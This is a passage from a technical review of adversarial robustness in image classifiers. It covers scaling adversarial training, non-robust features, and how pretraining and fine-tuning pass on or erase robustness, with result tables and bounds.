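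The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, which already has 1.28 million training images. Generated images raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3% at a perturbation size of 4/255.

### A billion parameters and a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained vision transformers adversarially on up to about 1.3 billion images. To reduce computation, they split training into two stages. The long first stage used small images (usually 112 by 112 pixels) and usually a one-step attack. The short second stage used images of 224 by 224 pixels and a three-step attack. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

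The two largest datasets contain captioned web images without class labels. For these, the image encoder learned to match adversarially perturbed images with their captions, using a frozen, pretrained text encoder. Apart from the perturbations, this objective is close to CLIP's.

The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. Every dataset listed after ImageNet was an addition to it.

| Network | Largest dataset | Images processed in first stage | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 |
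|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (1.3M) | 256M | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet (1.3M) | 256M | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet (1.3M) | 256M | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k (13M) | 256M | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k (13M) | 789M | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k (13M) | 789M | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400M) | 2.56B | 80.5% | 62.2% |
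| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3B) | 5.12B | 83.3% | 68.2% |

For ViT-L, training on ten times as many different images raised robust accuracy by only 1.1 points when the total number processed stayed the same. Processing three times as many images in total added another 2.2 points. Much of the apparent benefit of larger datasets may therefore come from longer training. But Wang, Li and colleagues found that longer training brought diminishing gains on ImageNet alone, so a long schedule seems to need a large dataset.

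Larger models also helped only when there was more training data. ViT-H was no better than ViT-L on ImageNet but led by 2.2 points on ImageNet-21k, although the two models differed slightly in image size or attack steps during the first stage. Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw the same pattern under standard training, where larger ViTs did better only with more images.

Robust accuracy rose by 15.2 points from the first row to the last. The share of correct answers that the attack turned wrong fell from 28% to 18%, so higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole gain.

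The largest network, a ViT-g with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best was 59.6%, from a Swin transformer with 197 million parameters trained on ImageNet alone. The ViT-g took about 16 times as much computation. It also improved on earlier results against a kind of attack that its training didn't include. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, it scored 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained against the same kind of perturbation.

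The ViT-g has a tenth as many parameters as the low end of Bubeck and Sellke's range for ImageNet. Its result doesn't contradict their theorem, which applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training labels. The ViT-g processed each web image about four times on average, so it probably memorised little. But its result does suggest that parameter count was not the only thing that limited robustness on ImageNet in 2021.

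### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ does not. $E$ is higher when the generated images look less like real ones.

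According to the formula, a developer with more computation should increase network size and dataset size at about the same rate. Earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, scored 71.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The previous record was 70.7%, set by a network with 267 million parameters that took as much computation to train. A larger network trained on 500 million images reached 73.7%.

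The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect images. To find out why, three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set was 90.5%. In many of the images they missed, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like something else, such as a horse that now looked like a deer, in which case the original label was arguably no longer right.

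Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid for this reason. Leaving them out raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The ceiling is therefore below 100% partly because the test includes invalid images, and a smaller budget should produce fewer of them. The formula's close match to the human result may be partly luck, since the study tested only three people and the formula extrapolates far beyond the networks the team trained.

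Reaching the human level by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. The best network used more than $10^{21}$, so closing the remaining 17-point gap would take up to a billion times as much computation. That is an average gain of about two points for each tenfold increase.

### How strong the training attack has to be

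Scaling up adversarial training takes less compute if most of the training can use a weak attack. Wang, Li and colleagues found that this works if a stronger attack follows. ViT-B kept 52.5% accuracy under PGD when trained with one attack step in the first stage and three in the second, the same as with three steps throughout. Its accuracy was 50.6% with one step in both stages.

For text classifiers, robustness depended more on the attack used in training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training Pythia models need on Howe and colleagues' Spam task. The target was a success rate of at most 10% for a 128-step gradient-guided attack, with clean accuracy changing by no more than two points. Larger models needed fewer attacked texts, as Howe and colleagues had found, but no model of any size reached the target when the training texts contained random tokens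 instead of tokens chosen by a gradient-guided search.

Developers can also scale the computation a model uses while answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that for models that take both images and text, this can improve ordinary performance without improving robustness. The extra computation helped against strong image attacks when training, such as adversarial training, had prepared the model to use it. Most of the models tested were small.

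### The same increase in scale with and without an attacker

Both Bhojanapalli and colleagues and Wang, Li and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, increasing the training data from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k and then to hundreds of millions of images. Their results can therefore be roughly compared, although their perturbation budgets differ by a factor of four.

| Change | Standard training, PGD at 1/255 | Adversarial training, PGD at 4/255 |
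|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, ten times as many images | 13.0% → 16.2% | 55.0% → 56.1% (58.3% with longer training) |
| ViT-L/16, 300 to 400 million images | 13.0% → 19.7% | 55.0% → 62.2% |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 14.3% → 13.0% | 53.0% → 55.0% |

In the middle row, each tenfold increase in images added about 2.8 points with standard training and 2.9 with adversarial training. Which kind of training benefited more depends on the measure. The share of correct answers lost to the attack fell from 83% to 77% with standard training and from 27% to 23% with adversarial training, a larger relative drop. But the odds of a correct answer under attack rose by 64% with standard training and by only 35% with adversarial training. These figures provide no clear evidence that adversarial training increases the benefit of more data.

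The comparison also favors standard training, whose scores would probably have been much lower under AutoAttack. It leaves out the finding that ViT-B/16 became less robust as its dataset grew. Among the adversarially trained networks here, the only drop was 0.2 points, for ViT-H on ImageNet.

The difference is much larger when the perturbation budgets are equal. Aldahdooh and colleagues' ten networks with standard training, large and small, classified at most 1.6% of the images correctly under PGD at 4/255, so there was almost no robust accuracy for scale to improve. Wang, Li and colleagues' ViT-B/16 scored 53.0% at that budget after adversarial training on ImageNet alone. Using a larger network, about a thousand times as many images and a longer training schedule raised the score by 15.2 points.

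## Do fitted models inherit robustness or fragility from pretrained features?

Few developers can afford to train a network adversarially on a billion images. Most download a pretrained network and fit it to their own task. The fitted model may inherit stable features, fragile ones or both, and an influential theory of adversarial examples predicts that standard pretraining will pass on fragile features.

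### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that really do help to predict the label. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature be any function $h$ that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

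$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,h(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done their worst within the perturbation budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\,h(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

A simple model in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each equal to $0.0233\,y$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where the label $y$ is +1 or -1. Any single value has the same sign as $y$ only about 51% of the time, but their average does 99% of the time because the noise mostly cancels. An attacker can reduce that 99% to 1% by shifting every value by 0.0466 in the wrong direction, which is less than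 a twentieth of the noise.

A standard loss rewards any feature that helps predict the label, robust or not. If non-robust features are real patterns in photographs, they will predict the label just as well in a larger set of similar photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that models will remain vulnerable unless training explicitly discourages them from using non-robust features. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect the objective to matter more than scale.

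Their main evidence comes from a dataset that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A person would see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify ordinary test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

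Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how general these patterns are. They made one version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the patterns an ordinary supervised network relies on, and another that kept only those an adversarially trained network relies on. They then trained networks on each version with supervised, contrastive, masked and diffusion (noise-removal) objectives, and fitted linear probes. Each version's score was the probe's accuracy divided by the accuracy reached after the same kind of training on the original images. The robust patterns scored at least 0.791 with every objective, while the non-robust patterns scored as low as 0.307. In Ilyas and colleagues' supervised results, robust and non-robust patterns had scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823.

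Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one type of training. Perturbations also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, so a network pretrained without labels may have different weaknesses. The features can still cause problems for a developer who fine-tunes a supervised ImageNet network on labelled images, because both stages reward the same kind of shortcut.

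Some adversarial examples don't depend on predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacked network with four others trained the same way from different random starting weights. A perturbation that also changes the other networks' answers probably uses a pattern in the data, called a non-robust feature. The paper calls a perturbation that affects only the attacked network a bug. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizable share of successful attacks when the perturbation budget was small, and non-robust features dominated at larger budgets. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) protected mainly against bugs, which might help to explain why the SAM-trained ViT did so well in Shao and colleagues' tests with perturbations of a quarter of one brightness level.

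A fitted model could inherit either kind of weakness, because it starts from a copy of the pretrained weights.

### Seven datasets with and without ImageNet pretraining

*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) tested inheritance directly by comparing three ResNet-18s on each of seven datasets: one trained from scratch, a linear probe on frozen ImageNet features, and a fully fine-tuned ImageNet network. Six datasets contain photographs. The seventh, Alphabet, contains synthetic letters with random shifts and noise, with 1,000 training images per letter.

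The main attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.5. The paper gives no unit, but the scores make sense only if this means half of one brightness level (0.5/255). Each table cell lists clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and, where available, accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

| Dataset | From scratch | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 / 40.23 / 5.61 | 86.45 / 3.38 | 89.78 / 15.70 / 1.04 |
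| NICO | 81.29 / 53.45 / 13.06 | 91.03 / 10.34 | 94.27 / 28.33 / 5.57 |
| Flowers | 61.29 / 55.96 / 3.48 | 87.98 / 8.23 | 91.98 / 27.86 / 11.35 |
| Cars | 74.54 / 53.61 / 3.46 | 41.90 / 0.12 | 81.25 / 18.57 / 2.46 |
| Food | 74.52 / 28.24 / 2.45 | 58.59 / 0.74 | 78.93 / 22.30 / 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 / 57.33 / 18.61 | 78.48 / 0.00 | 95.54 / 1.34 / 0.41 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 / 99.92 / 99.69 | 59.60 / 0.00 | 99.94 / 2.90 / 0.00 |

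Fine-tuned networks had higher clean accuracy than networks trained without pretraining on all six photograph datasets, but lower accuracy under PGD on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised clean accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 56 points. The linear probes had even lower robust accuracy, so updating the pretrained features made them less fragile here.

Zhang and colleagues also found that fragility grew as the new images differed more from ImageNet, which they measured by comparing the pretrained network's features for the two sets. On the datasets that differed most, PGD caused the fine-tuned network to misclassify almost all of the images it had previously classified correctly.

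### Is the fine-tuned network worse by every measure?

The paper describes the fine-tuned network as less accurate than the one trained from scratch under every further attack, but its table shows the fine-tuned network as more accurate in two of 28 comparisons. On Flowers under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 11.35%, against 3.48% for the network trained from scratch. On Food under FGSM at a budget of 2, the figures were 4.97% and 4.29%.

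AutoAttack also shrinks the gap almost everywhere else. Averaged over the six photograph datasets, the networks trained from scratch led 48.1% to 19.0% under PGD but only 7.8% to 3.5% under AutoAttack. On Cars, the lead fell from 35 points to one.

PGD was probably failing on the networks trained from scratch. At a budget of 0.5, FGSM lowered their accuracy more than ten-step PGD did on five of the seven datasets, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. On Flowers, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 3.48%, while PGD with four times the budget reduced it only to 39.31%. These networks may have become extremely confident by fitting their small training sets completely, which would weaken PGD.

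The result holds up best on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet. Under AutoAttack, networks trained from scratch kept 18.61% on CIFAR-10 and 99.69% on Alphabet, while fine-tuned networks kept 0.41% and 0.00%. Networks could learn both tasks well without pretraining. For the smaller photograph collections, Zhang and colleagues show that fine-tuned networks are usually somewhat more fragile, but the large gaps under PGD arise mostly because that attack is weak.

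The same caution applies to their results on scale, because the paper reports no AutoAttack scores for them. They fine-tuned five networks of increasing size, from ResNet-18 to a wide ResNet-101 with about 11 times as many parameters. Average accuracy under PGD rose steadily from 16.71% to 29.64%, and clean accuracy rose from 90.24% to 93.01%. The share of correct answers lost to the attack fell from 81% to 69%, so the larger networks' answers became more stable under PGD.

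In another test, Zhang and colleagues pretrained networks on the same amount of data, 50,000 images of ten classes, taken either from CIFAR-10 or from ImageNet's animals, then fine-tuned them on Pets. The ImageNet animals gave better clean accuracy (75.91% against 62.85%) but lower accuracy under PGD (17.03% against 26.49%). The researchers argue that a harder pretraining task makes a network rely more on non-robust features. But CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, so they contain little of the fine detail that a network could learn to depend on.

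### Perturbations made on the pretrained network

Fine-tuning could also have caused the lower robust accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from pretraining. They computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to every image, using only the pretrained ImageNet network and no labels from the new tasks. Adding it to images from the new tasks sharply reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch.

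A universal perturbation computed on the finished Alphabet network also fooled that network at the very beginning of fine-tuning, before it could have learned much from the letters. This perturbation looked like noise. The one for the network trained from scratch showed visible edges of the target letter, so an attacker had to add part of an "A" to an image to make that network predict "A".

This is good evidence that specific weaknesses pass from the pretrained network to the fine-tuned one. It doesn't show whether those weaknesses are non-robust features of ImageNet photographs or bugs in one set of weights, because the fine-tuned network shares both its weights and its pretraining data with the attacked network. Testing the same perturbation on networks fine-tuned from a separate ImageNet pretraining run would help distinguish these explanations.

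*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested inherited weaknesses on a much larger scale, using 352 models fitted to four datasets from 21 families of networks pretrained without labels. Its "backbone attack" uses PGD to find a separate perturbation for each image that changes the direction of the pretrained network's features as much as possible. The attack requires no information about the fitted model's task, data or head. It beat a strong method that repeatedly queries the fitted model, and often came close to attacks with full access to the fitted weights. The success rates of all the attacks compared overstate the damage, because they include images that the model would have misclassified anyway.

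Inherited weaknesses matter because anyone can download a popular pretrained network and prepare attacks on it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) starts from this threat and assumes that the attacker's perturbations still work after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can add fragility too. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fitted a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k to Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, and tracked its accuracy during training. With several fitting methods, including full fine-tuning, accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose to about 25% after some 400 updates, then fell to about 10% by the end. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within the first 1,000 updates. The early rise is unsurprising, since a model with an untrained head gets almost nothing right with or without an attack. The later fall suggests that the model learned new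 non-robust features from Caltech256. A weak attack probably doesn't explain the fall, because models usually become more confident during training, which tends to make PGD less effective and would therefore raise accuracy.

### What stable features guarantee

Nern and colleagues prove two theorems about a linear head $W$ on frozen features $g$. Both apply however $g$ came about, so they would cover robustness from scale as well as robustness from an adversarial loss. The first uses the adversarial sensitivity score described earlier, which for $n$ images is

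$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \|g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i)\|_2.$$

This theorem limits how much an attack can raise the classifier's loss. Suppose the loss changes by at most $C_1$ times any change in the classifier's outputs and always lies between 0 and $C_2$. For independently drawn images, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$L_{\text{adv}} - L \;\le\; C_1\,\Lambda(W)\,S + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

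Here $L$ is the expected loss on ordinary images, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the expected loss under attack, and $\Lambda(W)$ measures the size of the head's weights. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $C_1$ is 2 and $\Lambda(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. The last term accounts for sampling error in the choice of images. With 10,000 images and $\rho = 0.05$, it is about $0.014\,C_2$.

The proof relies on the fact that, with a linear head, an attack that moves the features by a distance $s$ can change the score for a class by at most $s$ times the length of that class's weight vector.

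The guarantee is loose in practice. For CIFAR-10 images and a network adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-100, Nern and colleagues measured a sensitivity score of 0.98 and a longest row of 4.4. Ignoring the sampling term, the theorem's bound on the increase in loss is $2 \times 4.4 \times 0.98 \approx 8.6$, whereas the increase measured under PGD was 0.74.

The other theorem concerns a single image. If the classifier chooses class $y$, no perturbation within the budget can change its answer as long as

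$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{|f(x)_y - f(x)_j|}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

for every allowed $\delta$. The numerator is the gap between the scores for the chosen class and a rival, and the denominator is the distance between their weight vectors.

Suppose the score gap to the closest rival is 3 and the weight distance is 1.5, so the right-hand side is 2. If an attacker can move the features by at most 1.2, the gap can shrink by at most $1.5 \times 1.2 = 1.8$. At least 1.2 of the gap remains, so the attacker cannot change the answer.

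If the attacker can move the features by 5, the condition fails, but the classifier may still be robust. The effect on the gap depends on the angle $\theta$ between the feature change and the direction that favours the rival:

$$\text{reduction in gap} = 1.5 \times 5 \times \cos\theta = 7.5\cos\theta.$$

The answer changes only if this exceeds 3, which requires an angle below about 66 degrees. A feature change at right angles to that direction doesn't affect the gap, and the attacker may have no perturbation that moves the features in a direction that closes it. The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be robust.

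In Nern and colleagues' experiments with the CIFAR-100 features, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 images withstood PGD, but only 13.4% met the condition. Every image that met it withstood the attack. Even those images aren't strictly proven robust, because the researchers used PGD to estimate how far the features could move, and PGD may miss the largest change.

The theorems therefore explain how a linear probe can inherit robustness, but they don't prove that it must inherit fragility, because a head could in principle ignore the unstable directions in the features. The evidence that ordinary heads don't ignore them is experimental. It includes Zhang and colleagues' linear probes and the strong correlation that Çağatan and colleagues found between vulnerability on ImageNet and vulnerability under linear probes.

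A small experiment by Nern and colleagues shows how much the pretraining loss can affect the sensitivity score. They pretrained versions of one small network to predict the orientation of simple shapes in synthetic images. With changes to each pixel value limited to 16/255, the score was 29.25 before training, 23.80 after standard training and 2.29 after adversarial training. Differences in the overall scale of the features could explain part of this, but all three networks have the same architecture and the two trained ones learned from the same images.

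*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proves a related result for contrastive learning. It gives an upper bound on the fitted model's loss under attack in terms of that model's ordinary loss and the pretrained network's contrastive loss on adversarially perturbed inputs.

### Robust features under a new head

Shafahi and colleagues trained a new CIFAR-10 classifier on frozen CIFAR-100 features and got 17.7% robust accuracy. They also tested which parts of a network make it robust. They divided an adversarially trained network into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained only those on ordinary images. When they retrained just the final layers, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose slightly, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. Most of the robustness therefore came from the features, and a head trained without adversarial examples could preserve it.

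More robustness carries over when the new task is similar to the original one. Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a network on half of CIFAR-100's classes and fitted new heads to its frozen features. Robust accuracy was 25.16% on the same classes and 15.86% on the other half. When the source network had only standard training, both figures were 0.00%.

Image size also affects robustness. Nern and colleagues fitted linear probes for CIFAR-10 to a network adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. Against perturbations of size 1/255, robust accuracy was 16% when they enlarged the images to 256 pixels across and 57% at 128 pixels. The smaller size reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. A low robustness score on a new task can therefore partly reflect how the developer prepares the images.

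A more complex head can make fragile features look robust. Shafahi and colleagues put networks with up to five hidden layers on top of standard ImageNet features and tested them on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% with a linear head to 6.61% with five hidden layers. They suspected that the larger heads had become so confident that the gradient vanished. When they switched to a loss that avoids this problem, accuracy fell back to 0.00%. When they put larger heads on adversarially pretrained features, the models remained robust under the improved attack.

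Full fine-tuning on ordinary images can erase inherited robustness because it lets the features drift. To limit this, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the robust source network:

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - g_0(x)\|_2,$$

where $g_0$ is the source network's feature extractor. Going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with almost no penalty gave 89.07% clean accuracy but only 0.61% robust accuracy at 8/255. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the figures were 79.35% and 17.61%. The frozen features had given 72.05% and 17.70%, so the penalty recovered seven points of clean accuracy at almost no cost in robustness.

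Zhang and colleagues compared standard and adversarial ImageNet pretraining by fully fine-tuning the same ResNet-18 on the seven datasets without adversarial examples. Adversarial pretraining raised average accuracy under PGD from 16.7% to 70.4% but lowered average clean accuracy from 90.2% to 84.7%. Clean accuracy fell most on Cars, from 81.25% to 61.87%.

A larger perturbation budget may explain why Nern and colleagues found, by contrast, that full fine-tuning reduced a robust CIFAR-100 network to 3.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their budget was 8/255, about 16 times as large as Zhang and colleagues', and fine-tuning may preserve resistance to very small perturbations while removing resistance to larger ones. Because the two groups also used different source datasets and learning rates, evaluating one fine-tuned network over a range of budgets would test this explanation better.

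## Can the fitting step supply robustness that pretraining did not?

Ordinary fine-tuning can erase a network's robustness, but adversarial fitting might add robustness that pretraining did not provide. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combined standard or adversarial pretraining with standard or adversarial fitting, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Comparing these combinations can show how much each stage contributes.

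The three pretraining tasks need no labels. In Selfie, the network picks the patch that belongs in a masked part of the image. In Rotation, it predicts how far the image has been turned, and in Jigsaw, it works out how shuffled patches fit together. During adversarial pretraining, an attacker perturbs the image to make the network fail at these tasks. The fitted network then takes its first three blocks from the pretrained ResNet, and its later layers start from random weights.

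The table gives accuracy after full fine-tuning, first on clean inputs and then under a 20-step PGD attack. The ranges cover the three pretraining tasks. The paper prints the perturbation budget as 8/225, presumably a misprint for 8/255.

| Pretraining | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Passes through the data (adversarial fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 0.0% | 84.7% / 47.2% | 99 |
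| Standard | 93.9–95.5% / 0.0% | 85.2–86.7% / 50.4–51.0% | 45–60 |
| Adversarial | 93.1–94.8% / 0.0% | 84.5–86.0% / 49.6–51.1% | 46–50 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that adversarial fine-tuning supplies most of the robustness and that adversarial pretraining mainly speeds up that fine-tuning. The first conclusion is clearly right, but the second credits adversarial pretraining with a speedup that standard pretraining also provides. Averaged over the three tasks, adversarial fine-tuning took 50 passes after standard pretraining and 48 after adversarial pretraining.

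The abstract reports that adversarial pretraining with Selfie raised robust accuracy by 3.83 points, but standard pretraining with Selfie raised it by 3.20 points. With Rotation and Jigsaw, standard pretraining gave slightly higher robust accuracy than adversarial pretraining.

One reason may be that the main experiments used the same CIFAR-10 images for pretraining and fitting, so adversarial pretraining had no new images to learn from. Hendrycks and colleagues, who pretrained adversarially on about 26 times as many images, gained 11.6 points. When Chen and colleagues increased the pretraining set from 30,000 to 150,000 images, robust accuracy rose from 49.6% to 50.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 85.3% to 85.2%, although they describe steady growth in both.

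The zeros in the table also fit the earlier suggestion that ordinary full fine-tuning preserves resistance only to perturbations as small as those Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Keeping robustness under an ordinary linear probe

Chen and colleagues also froze the three inherited blocks and trained only the later layers, which is more than a linear probe trains. After adversarial pretraining, robust accuracy was between 2.7% and 18.2% when the fitting step used ordinary images. It was between 32.6% and 45.1% when the fitting step used adversarial images. So even with adversarially pretrained features, most of the robustness depended on the fitting step.

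Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, did much better with a plain linear probe trained on ordinary images. Their pretraining method, AdvCL, extends the contrastive loss from two versions of each image to four:

1. Two randomly altered copies, $\tau_1(x)$ and $\tau_2(x)$, as in ordinary contrastive training.
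2. An attacked version of the unaltered image, $x+\delta$.
3. The image's fine detail alone, $x_h$, which the software extracts with a Fourier transform.

The network learns to give all four similar features, while the attacker picks $\delta$ to make that as hard as possible. AdvCL also makes up labels. Another network, pretrained without labels on ImageNet, computes features for the CIFAR-10 images, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images into groups. The new network then learns to predict each image's group $c$ under attack. The full objective is

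$$\min_{g,\,h} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{con}}\big(\tau_1(x), \tau_2(x), x+\delta, x_h\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(h(g(x+\delta')),\, c\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is a temporary head for predicting the groups and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that task.

The next table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. RoCL and ACL are earlier methods that add adversarial perturbations to contrastive training. Every row uses adversarial pretraining.

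| Pretraining method | Linear probe, PGD | Linear probe, AutoAttack | Adversarial full fine-tuning, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' three tasks combined | 18.2% | 16.1% | 48.1% |
| RoCL | 39.5% | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| ACL | 42.9% | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 42.6% | 49.8% |
| Supervised | 44.4% | 42.2% | 46.2% |

With a linear probe, AdvCL beat the best earlier label-free method by 3.4 points under AutoAttack. Its lead over supervised adversarial training was 6 points under PGD but only 0.4 under AutoAttack, so the PGD evaluation overstated AdvCL's advantage.

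Fan and colleagues tested the method's parts only with PGD, which matters for judging what each part contributes. Attacking the unaltered image instead of the altered copies brought the largest gain, from at most 43.5% to 50.2%. Adding the made-up labels raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5%. The fine-detail version, which they present as one of their main improvements, added 0.3 points, less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images.

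The two studies are compatible. With frozen features, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 16% to 43% depending on the pretraining method. After adversarial full fine-tuning, all five methods scored between 46% and 50%. Adversarial full fine-tuning largely evens out differences in pretraining because it can change every weight, whereas a linear probe cannot change the features.

The pretraining task probably explains why Chen and colleagues' frozen features did so poorly. Adversarial training on rotation prediction stabilises the features that reveal an image's orientation, but it can leave the features that distinguish a cat from a dog fragile. A contrastive loss compares whole feature vectors, so it stabilises more of the features that a later head might use.

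AdvCL's features kept less of their robustness on a new dataset. When Fan and colleagues transferred the features from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, the linear probe scored 25.7% under AutoAttack and adversarial full fine-tuning scored 34.7%. Full fine-tuning therefore added nine points, compared with seven on CIFAR-10.

### Standard pretraining as a starting point

A network with no robustness can still be a good starting point for adversarial training. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with and without standard pretraining on ImageNet or ImageNet-21k. Pretraining raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by about 16 points on average.

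The ViT without pretraining resisted attacks on only about 30% of its own training images. Convolutional networks often have the opposite problem, robust overfitting. Standard pretraining therefore seems to help the ViT mainly by giving it starting weights from which it can learn the harder task. Once the network can fit its training data, better starting weights may add little, which would explain why pretraining on ImageNet-21k did slightly worse than pretraining on ImageNet, despite using more than ten times as many images.

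The pretrained ViT had also seen many more photographs than the one trained from scratch, so the extra images could account for some of the 16 points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) removed that difference by using ImageNet for both pretraining and adversarial training. It started adversarial training either from random weights or from a model that had already completed standard training on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 after 50 passes of adversarial training. A convolutional stem is a small stack of convolutional layers that replaces the step where a network cuts the image into patches.

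| Network | Random start | Standard model as start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 4.6 |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 7.3 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 9.9 |

Clean accuracy rose too, by about five to eight points. Some of the gain may come from extra training, though none of it can come from new images. The networks that started from a standard model had already been through a long first stage, which takes little compute compared with adversarial training.

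Starting adversarial training from a standard model also made other improvements possible. A ConvNeXt that started from random weights failed to train with heavy data augmentation. When training started from a standard model, the same augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, and extending adversarial training to 300 passes raised it to 48.6%.

Singh and colleagues found no benefit from pretraining on ImageNet-21k either. In three comparisons with starting models pretrained only on ImageNet, robust accuracy changed by +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3 points. These changes are smaller than the sampling error of a single score on their 5,000 test images, which is about 0.7 points. More images did help when Wang, Li and colleagues used them in adversarial training itself, so the stage at which extra images are used seems to matter.

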